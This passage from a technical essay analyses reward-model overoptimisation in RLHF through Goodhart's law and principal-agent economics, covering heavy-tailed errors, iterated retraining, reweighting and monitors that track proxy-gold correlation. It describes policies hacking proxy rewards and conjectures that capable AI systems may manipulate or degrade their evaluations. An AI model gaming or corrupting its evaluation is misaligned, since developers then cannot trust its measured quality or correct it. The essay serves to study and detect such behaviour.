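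For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion answers. If a policy produces them once in a thousand answers, the average error rises by about 15, or 17 standard deviations. The KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats, because the policy's other answers follow the original distribution. If the errors followed a bell curve, raising the average by 17 standard deviations would take about 150 nats.

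The χ² divergence is a much stronger warning sign. It is about 1 million for this policy, so √χ² is about 1,000. With r at 0.7, the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues derived would be about 714 standard deviations of the proxy, far more than the gain of at most 17.

Simple selection can also fail. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) consider a gold reward spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an independent error that follows a power law. As selection on the proxy becomes stricter, the average gold reward rises and then falls back to its starting level. They estimate that selection can start to backfire when the chosen fraction is smaller than √(1/r² − 1), where r is the correlation between the proxy and the gold reward. This threshold is 14% when r is 0.99, and choosing the top 1% safely would require an r of 0.99995. With bell-shaped errors,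 there is no such limit even when r is 0.7.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) classifies such outcomes by the level the average gold reward reaches. In the benign form, the correlation between the two rewards fades among the highest-scoring answers, but the average gold reward still rises towards its maximum. In the weak form, the average gold reward stays below some limit short of that maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum. The table applies these definitions to cases from both papers.

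| Gold reward | Error | Average gold reward as selection gets stricter | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | Rises without limit | Benign |
| Even, from 0 to 1 | Exponential, independent | Rises, then levels off below 1 | Weak |
| Even, from 0 to 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then returns to the average | Weak |
| Exponential | Power law, larger when gold is low | Falls to zero | Strong |

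Even if gold reward and error are correlated, the gold reward keeps rising as long as the two follow a joint bell curve and the gold reward's correlation with the proxy is positive. In the last row, by contrast, large errors occur mainly on bad answers, so selecting for error also selects against value. The gold reward falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the tail's weight alone does not determine the damage.

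Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. The scores of 16,000 passages written by a chat model were close to a bell curve, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with extreme scores. If a policy produced the highest-scoring text from this search 1% of the time, it would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and a better search might have found higher scores.

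Optimisation sometimes lowered the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which should not happen if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of the gold reward. Kwa and colleagues think this was probably because the errors depend on the gold reward, although they accept that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the public ones.

They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of gold reward. The gold reward follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Answers with a gold reward between −1 and 1 have an error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. The proxy's correlation with the gold reward is 0.52. Answers with a proxy reward above 1 have an average gold reward of 0.74, but those above 3 average only 0.34, because nearly all of them are ordinary answers with lucky errors. (Kwa and colleagues say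 that the average approaches zero under ever stricter selection. It in fact creeps back up towards 1, since an answer near the top of the ordinary range needs less luck, but it can't go beyond that.)

### What α measures

Gao and colleagues used their two curves for the gold reward to separate regressional from extremal Goodhart. Proxy rewards rose roughly linearly with d, the square root of the KL divergence, while the gold reward's initial benefit was αd. They interpret the gap between the two slopes as regressional Goodhart.

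In the bell-curve model, if the gold reward has a standard deviation of 1, its slope against distance is √2 × r and the proxy's is √2/r. With r at 0.7, these slopes are 0.99 and 2.02, so about half of the rise in the proxy is error at every distance. β, which measures how much the curve bends, is zero.

This reading also explains their prediction about replacing the proxy during training. A proxy trained on new comparisons has new errors, but the policy selects for those too, so each round loses the same share of the proxy's gain. Replacing the proxy therefore reduces only the part of the decline that β describes. Averaging several proxies with independent errors would raise r, which would raise α.

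The evidence for this reading is limited. A straight line did not fit the proxy rewards well for best-of-n, so the slope that α should fall below is uncertain. Larger proxies should have a higher r and so a higher α, but a single α fitted proxies of every size in reinforcement learning. That comparison is rough, because the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula means that α is not the curve's initial slope. Gao and colleagues also say that causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. For instance, if informative answers tend to be long, a proxy may reward length, and making answers longer without adding information would then raise the proxy reward but not the gold reward.

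More basically, one source of error can affect both coefficients. An independent power-law error is purely regressional, but it makes the gold reward fall after a peak, so the fitted β would be larger. In the example from Kwa and colleagues, the same errors on ordinary answers both weaken the initial gain and cause the later fall. So α equals the regressional part only if the distribution of the independent errors is close to a bell curve, which the fitted curves alone cannot show.

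## Whether extremal Goodhart is distortion

In the vector model, distortion is the angle between what raises value and what raises the measure, and this angle stays the same whatever the piece rate. In extremal Goodhart, the proxy is a good guide to value for ordinary behaviour but becomes a bad one as optimisation moves the policy away from that behaviour. Extremal Goodhart therefore counts as distortion only if the angle can change.

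### Gross value and net value

Gross value is value before subtracting the cost of effort. An agent on rate b produces gross value of b|f||g|cos θ, which is a straight line in b. If the angle is below 90 degrees, gross value keeps rising however high the rate. If the angle is above 90 degrees, gross value falls from the start. It can't rise first and fall later. Only net value, the surplus, does that:

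net value = b f·g − ½b²|g|²

The best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted has the same shape:

gold reward = αd − βd²

The first curve turns down because of effort costs, so a firm that recorded only the value its mechanics produced would never see a peak. The second turns down because the gold reward itself falls.

One way to diagnose over-optimisation is therefore to check whether gross value falls or only net value does. If only net value falls, a fixed angle can explain it. If gross value rises and then falls, the agent's direction of movement must have turned away from value.

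The Sears mechanic passes this test when needless repairs are merely useless, because every increase in the piece rate produces more needed repairs. Suppose instead that customers forgive an occasional needless repair but lose trust as the number grows, so that a₂ needless repairs reduce the firm's value by ½a₂² through lost reputation. The marginal products of value are then (1, −a₂), and the second falls as the mechanic does more needless repairs.

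| Piece rate | Harmless: gross value | Harmless: net value | Mounting harm: angle | Mounting harm: gross value | Mounting harm: net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 45° | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 72° | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 90° | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 2.00 | −2.00 | 108° | 0 | −4.00 |

When harm mounts, gross value peaks at a rate of 1, where the angle passes 90 degrees. The best rate for the firm is lower, at ⅓, because it also has to pay for the mechanic's effort. A developer who doesn't have to pay a model for its effort would keep optimizing until gross value peaked. Treating the angle as fixed is therefore a simplification that assumes value and the measure both rise linearly.

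### Falling value in ordinary jobs

Economists have their own explanation for falling gross value, which needs no unusual behaviour. Consider again the worker who divides ten hours between two tasks, where value is the product of the hours. If this worker would choose to spend three hours on the measured task, moving x more hours to it changes value by

x(4 − x)

This is the best-of-n formula with α = 4 and β = 1. Value peaks after two hours and returns to its starting level after four. The worker puts in ten hours throughout, so the fall is entirely in gross value.

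Holmstrom and Milgrom note that Baker had reached a related conclusion, that imperfect measures lead employers to weaken incentives. Baker's principal limits incentives because misdirected effort is expensive, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom's homeowner does so because an incentive would make the job worthless even before subtracting costs.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the competing-tasks argument to AI. In their model, an AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its output, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the developer's true objective, drives the system's behaviour. They prove that the system puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities.

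Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation gives the measured one its correct weight. With a budget of 1, total value is 1.41 when λ is 0, 1.34 when λ is ½ and 1 when λ is 1. All of this loss is gross, since total effort never changes. Value is highest when λ is 0 because the model assumes that a system free of the evaluation's influence would pursue the developer's objective perfectly. The model therefore can't explain why anyone would train on a reward model, or why the gold reward rises before it falls.

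Gross value can also rise and then fall while the angle between the two rewards stays the same. In the geometry of Karwowski and colleagues, this happens because the policy has to change direction when some action's probability reaches zero. The gold reward fell after a peak in 19.3% of about 30,000 data points from small simulated environments with randomly chosen rewards. These environments contain no region where the relationship between the rewards stops holding, so a fall in gross value alone does not establish extremal Goodhart.

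### Blocking the on-ramps

The traffic controller that Laidlaw and colleagues studied is a better example. When it blocked the on-ramps to raise average speed, its gold reward was about 25 times as bad as the base policy's. The gold reward depends only on commuting time and subtracts nothing for the policy's effort or for training, so this is a fall in gross value.

The cause differs from that in the ten-hour job. There, an employer who knows how value depends on the hours can work out in advance that a nine-to-one split is bad, and such a split is not strange. But ordinary traffic gave the designers almost no evidence about blocked ramps. Average speed is a sensible proxy for the way people normally drive, but it becomes a terrible one when the driving is chosen to maximise it.

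The test also needs a trustworthy measure of gross value. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train their chatbot directly on the gold reward for comparison, because they found that enough optimisation could hack that reward too. So a gold reward that is still rising doesn't prove that true value is also rising.

### Reading β as extremal Goodhart

An example shows how a changing angle can produce the best-of-n curve. Suppose that an answer L hundred words long has true quality 4L − L², and that the proxy rewards only length. The lengths of the base policy's answers follow a bell curve with an average of 100 words and a standard deviation of 20. If optimisation lengthens the average answer by x hundred words, average quality changes by x(2 − x). Average quality therefore peaks when the average answer is 200 words long and returns to its starting level at 300.

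If the policy shifts the whole bell curve, as in the earlier bell-curve model, and we measure quality in standard deviations, this becomes

gold reward = d(1.40 − 0.20d)

The first number is √2 × 0.99, where 0.99 is the correlation between length and quality under the base policy. The second comes entirely from the bend in the relationship between length and quality. Here α describes how good the proxy is near the base policy, and β describes how quickly it gets worse as the policy moves away.

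Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to extremal Goodhart, and they interpret the smooth fall in β for larger proxies as a gain in robustness. They also compare the effect to a 2020 result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who showed that a proxy that ignores some relevant features can, under certain conditions, lead to unlimited losses.

That comparison links β to the economics of competing tasks. A test that ignored creativity reduced the teacher's creative work only when test preparation drew on the same energy. Likewise, if a proxy ignores accuracy, the gold reward will fall only if the policy sacrifices accuracy to get something else. Some of β may therefore reflect familiar trade-offs between qualities rather than behaviour absent from the reward model's training data.

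Heavy-tailed random errors can also bend the curve, as the previous section explained, so β has at least three possible sources. A reader of an online post about the paper doubted that Goodhart effects separate so neatly. The paper's lead author, who posts as leogao, partly agreed, replying that some regressional Goodhart separates cleanly, where the error meets the paper's assumptions, but that the rest is "a bit blurry".

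### Why the base policy cannot show where the angle turns

In the length example, the correlation between the proxy and quality is 0.99 under the base policy, although optimising the proxy will eventually ruin the answers. If quality peaked at 300 words instead of 200, the correlation would be 0.998. A developer with an ordinary sample of scored answers could not tell these cases apart, because 200 words is five standard deviations above the average length, and only about one answer in 3.5 million reaches it.

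*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example where the bad answer is less rare. A model has three possible answers to a prompt, and the proxy is a weighted average of an answer's acceptability and a spurious score.

| Answer | Base policy | True acceptability | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

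The correlation between the last two columns is 0.88 under the base policy. As the KL penalty weakens, answer 1 replaces answer 2 and average acceptability rises from 0.74 to a peak of 0.86, when answer 3 makes up about 7% of the output. Average acceptability is back to 0.74 once answer 3 makes up about 31%. With no penalty, the model always gives answer 3, so average acceptability is 0.4.

A proxy with independent, bell-shaped errors can have the same correlation of 0.88, yet optimising it would raise the gold reward without limit. So the correlation doesn't determine whether the gold reward eventually starts to fall, let alone at what point. That depends on how the proxy errs on the answers that optimisation favours. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes a similar point about tails. In the most harmful case it describes, the correlation becomes negative among the highest-scoring answers.

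For a policy that multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(tS), where S is the proxy reward, there is an exact rule:

rate of change of average gold reward = covariance of S and gold reward under the current policy

The base policy's correlation gives the sign of this rate only at the first step. After that, the sign depends on the covariance among the answers the policy currently gives, and the gold reward peaks when that covariance reaches zero. The developer therefore needs to know the local angle, which changes as the policy is optimised.

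### Retraining the reward model on new answers

If extremal Goodhart occurs because the policy has left the region where the proxy was accurate, a developer can collect comparisons in the new region and train a new proxy. Gao and colleagues predicted that this would reduce extremal but not regressional Goodhart, because their formula for the gain from k rounds of retraining, βd log k, does not contain α.

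Suppose α is 1, β is ⅓ and the policy travels the distance at which the gain from a single proxy reaches its peak of 2.46. Over the same total distance, a second round adds 1.71, a third adds 1.00 and a fourth adds 0.71. So the formula implies diminishing returns to additional rounds even if every new proxy is as good as the first.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters. In each round, they paired the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, labelled the comparisons with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, and trained a new proxy. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. When each round restarted from the base policy, the gold reward stayed positive by the fourth round even at large divergences. The gap between proxy and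 gold rewards also narrowed, but improvements levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimisation remained.

The best results came from training each proxy on all the comparisons so far. This mixes two effects, because the fourth proxy had four times as much data as the first as well as newer data. But proxies trained only on the latest comparisons also largely avoided the collapse, with no more data than in the first round. The location of the data evidently matters as well as the amount, as the extremal explanation predicts. (This comparison used only four training runs for one of the settings, compared with eight for the others.)

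The experiment does not support the assumption that distances add up from round to round. Restarting from the base policy in every round worked best. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, which is closer to what Gao and colleagues had in mind, the policy overoptimised in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the last two rounds. A new proxy may score a policy's current answers accurately and still fail to help it recover, partly because a heavily optimised policy produces answers that vary too little to learn from.

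Only half of the prediction has therefore had a real test. Wolf and colleagues did not estimate α and β separately, so their results don't show whether retraining leaves regressional Goodhart unchanged. The gap that remained after four rounds could be regressional error, or extremal error that four rounds were too few to remove. Pooling the data should also reduce random errors in the proxy and so raise α, but the prediction holds α constant.

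*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that developers can get some of this benefit without new comparisons. Its method retrains the reward model on the old comparisons but gives more weight to those whose answers resemble the policy's current output. If the policy now gives each of the two answers in a comparison three times as often as the base policy did, that comparison gets nine times the weight. Policies trained this way did better than those trained with standard RLHF on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

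Reweighting works because a reward model of limited flexibility can't be accurate everywhere, and the weights affect where it is accurate. In the length example, a straight line fitted to answers of around 100 words rates longer answers higher, and even unlimited data from the base policy would not change that. Giving more weight to the longest answers would flatten the line. But reweighting cannot help if the old data contain no answers like the new ones, and the theoretical upper bound on its error rises in proportion to the largest weight.

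*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy exploited this until training collapsed. The paper proposes updating the reward model during training using the policy's hidden states, the internal activity from which it produces its answers, so that the scoring pattern never stays fixed for long. Like reweighting, this changes where the proxy is accurate. Whether it also makes the proxy match people's judgments in the new region depends on what information about quality the hidden states contain.

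### Penalties and local measurement

A penalty for leaving the base policy keeps the policy in the region where the developer measured the correlation, but it gives up some improvement and does not locate the turn. In the length example, the guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues derived is greatest at an average of about 134 words, which achieves 56% of the possible gain in quality. The guarantee would be greatest at the same average length if quality kept rising with length but random errors reduced the correlation to 0.99.

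To do better, the developer has to measure gold reward during training. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on reward hacking in legal reasoning models, proposes tracking the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of recent training. A correlation near 1 is healthy, and a drift towards zero or below is a sign of Goodhart's law.

The correlation may be a late warning sign. In the length example, it is still 0.96 when answers average 150 words and 0.87 at 175, then drops to 0.58 at 190 and zero at 200. The slope of quality against length falls earlier, halving by 150 words and again by 175. The slope measures how much gold reward the next step will add, while the correlation also depends on how much the answers vary. The correlation can also stay high just because the window pools easy and hard prompts.

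A second statistic in the same paper comes closer to separating a fixed angle from a changing one. The developer estimates a constant from the first tenth of training, multiplies the rise in true reward by it, and subtracts the result from the rise in the proxy. If regressional errors follow a bell curve, the proxy outpaces the true reward by the same factor throughout, so the difference stays near zero, and it grows only if that factor grows. The method assumes that nothing has gone wrong in the first tenth of training, and it needs true rewards for the whole run, which for most tasks means paying people to judge answers.

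Wang and Huang suggest examining the reward model itself. Unlike most human performance evaluations, it has a known structure, so a developer can calculate how much a small improvement in each quality would change the score, and compare the result with weights obtained from experts. Their distortion index for a quality is the weight the system effectively gives it divided by its true weight. In the earlier example with λ at ½, the index is 1 for the measured quality and ½ for the other.

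Because the budget is fixed, an index below 1 need not mean too little effort, contrary to Wang and Huang's claim. In the example, the measured quality gets 80% of the effort, when half would be ideal, and it would still get 78% if its index fell to 0.95. Only the comparison between indices is informative. The calculation also holds only near the answers at which the developer makes it, so the developer has to repeat it as the policy moves. It also can't include a quality that nobody has thought to list. The list grows quickly for agents that use tools, because using two tools together can go wrong in ways that using either alone cannot, and 20 tools form 190 pairs.

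### Matching the Goodhart effects to economic concepts

Extremal Goodhart is distortion in the sense that, at each point, the proxy pushes the policy in a direction other than the best one. But this distortion varies, whereas the formula for the best piece rate assumes that distortion is constant. Competing tasks are a closer match because they can make gross value fall. However, an employer usually knows much more about those tasks than a developer knows about answers that the base policy almost never gives.

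The other two Goodhart effects also have rough counterparts. Causal Goodhart resembles the example of earnings and stock prices that rise together because of the business cycle. Adversarial Goodhart resembles manipulation, such as the shifted shipment dates at Heinz. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if manipulation wastes resources, it can lower the best incentive strength just as noise does. Gao and colleagues thought in 2022 that their models were not capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that were. Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of capability, an AI system will stop gaming its evaluation and start to degrade the evaluation itself.

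| Goodhart effect | Nearest economic concept | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Distortion at a fixed angle, or noise if the error is new at each scoring and the policy acts first | Noise lowers the best piece rate only for risk-averse agents, and training is risk-neutral. Heavy-tailed errors can also make gross value fall, which a fixed angle cannot. |
| Extremal | Distortion at an angle that grows with distance, as when tasks compete | An employer can often foresee where value will turn. The base policy may provide almost no evidence about it. |
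| Causal | A common cause, such as the business cycle, that moves both the measure and value | Managers cannot create a boom, but a policy can produce the misleading feature itself, such as length. |
| Adversarial | Manipulation of the measure | Economic models usually take the measuring system as given. A capable AI system might be able to change it. |
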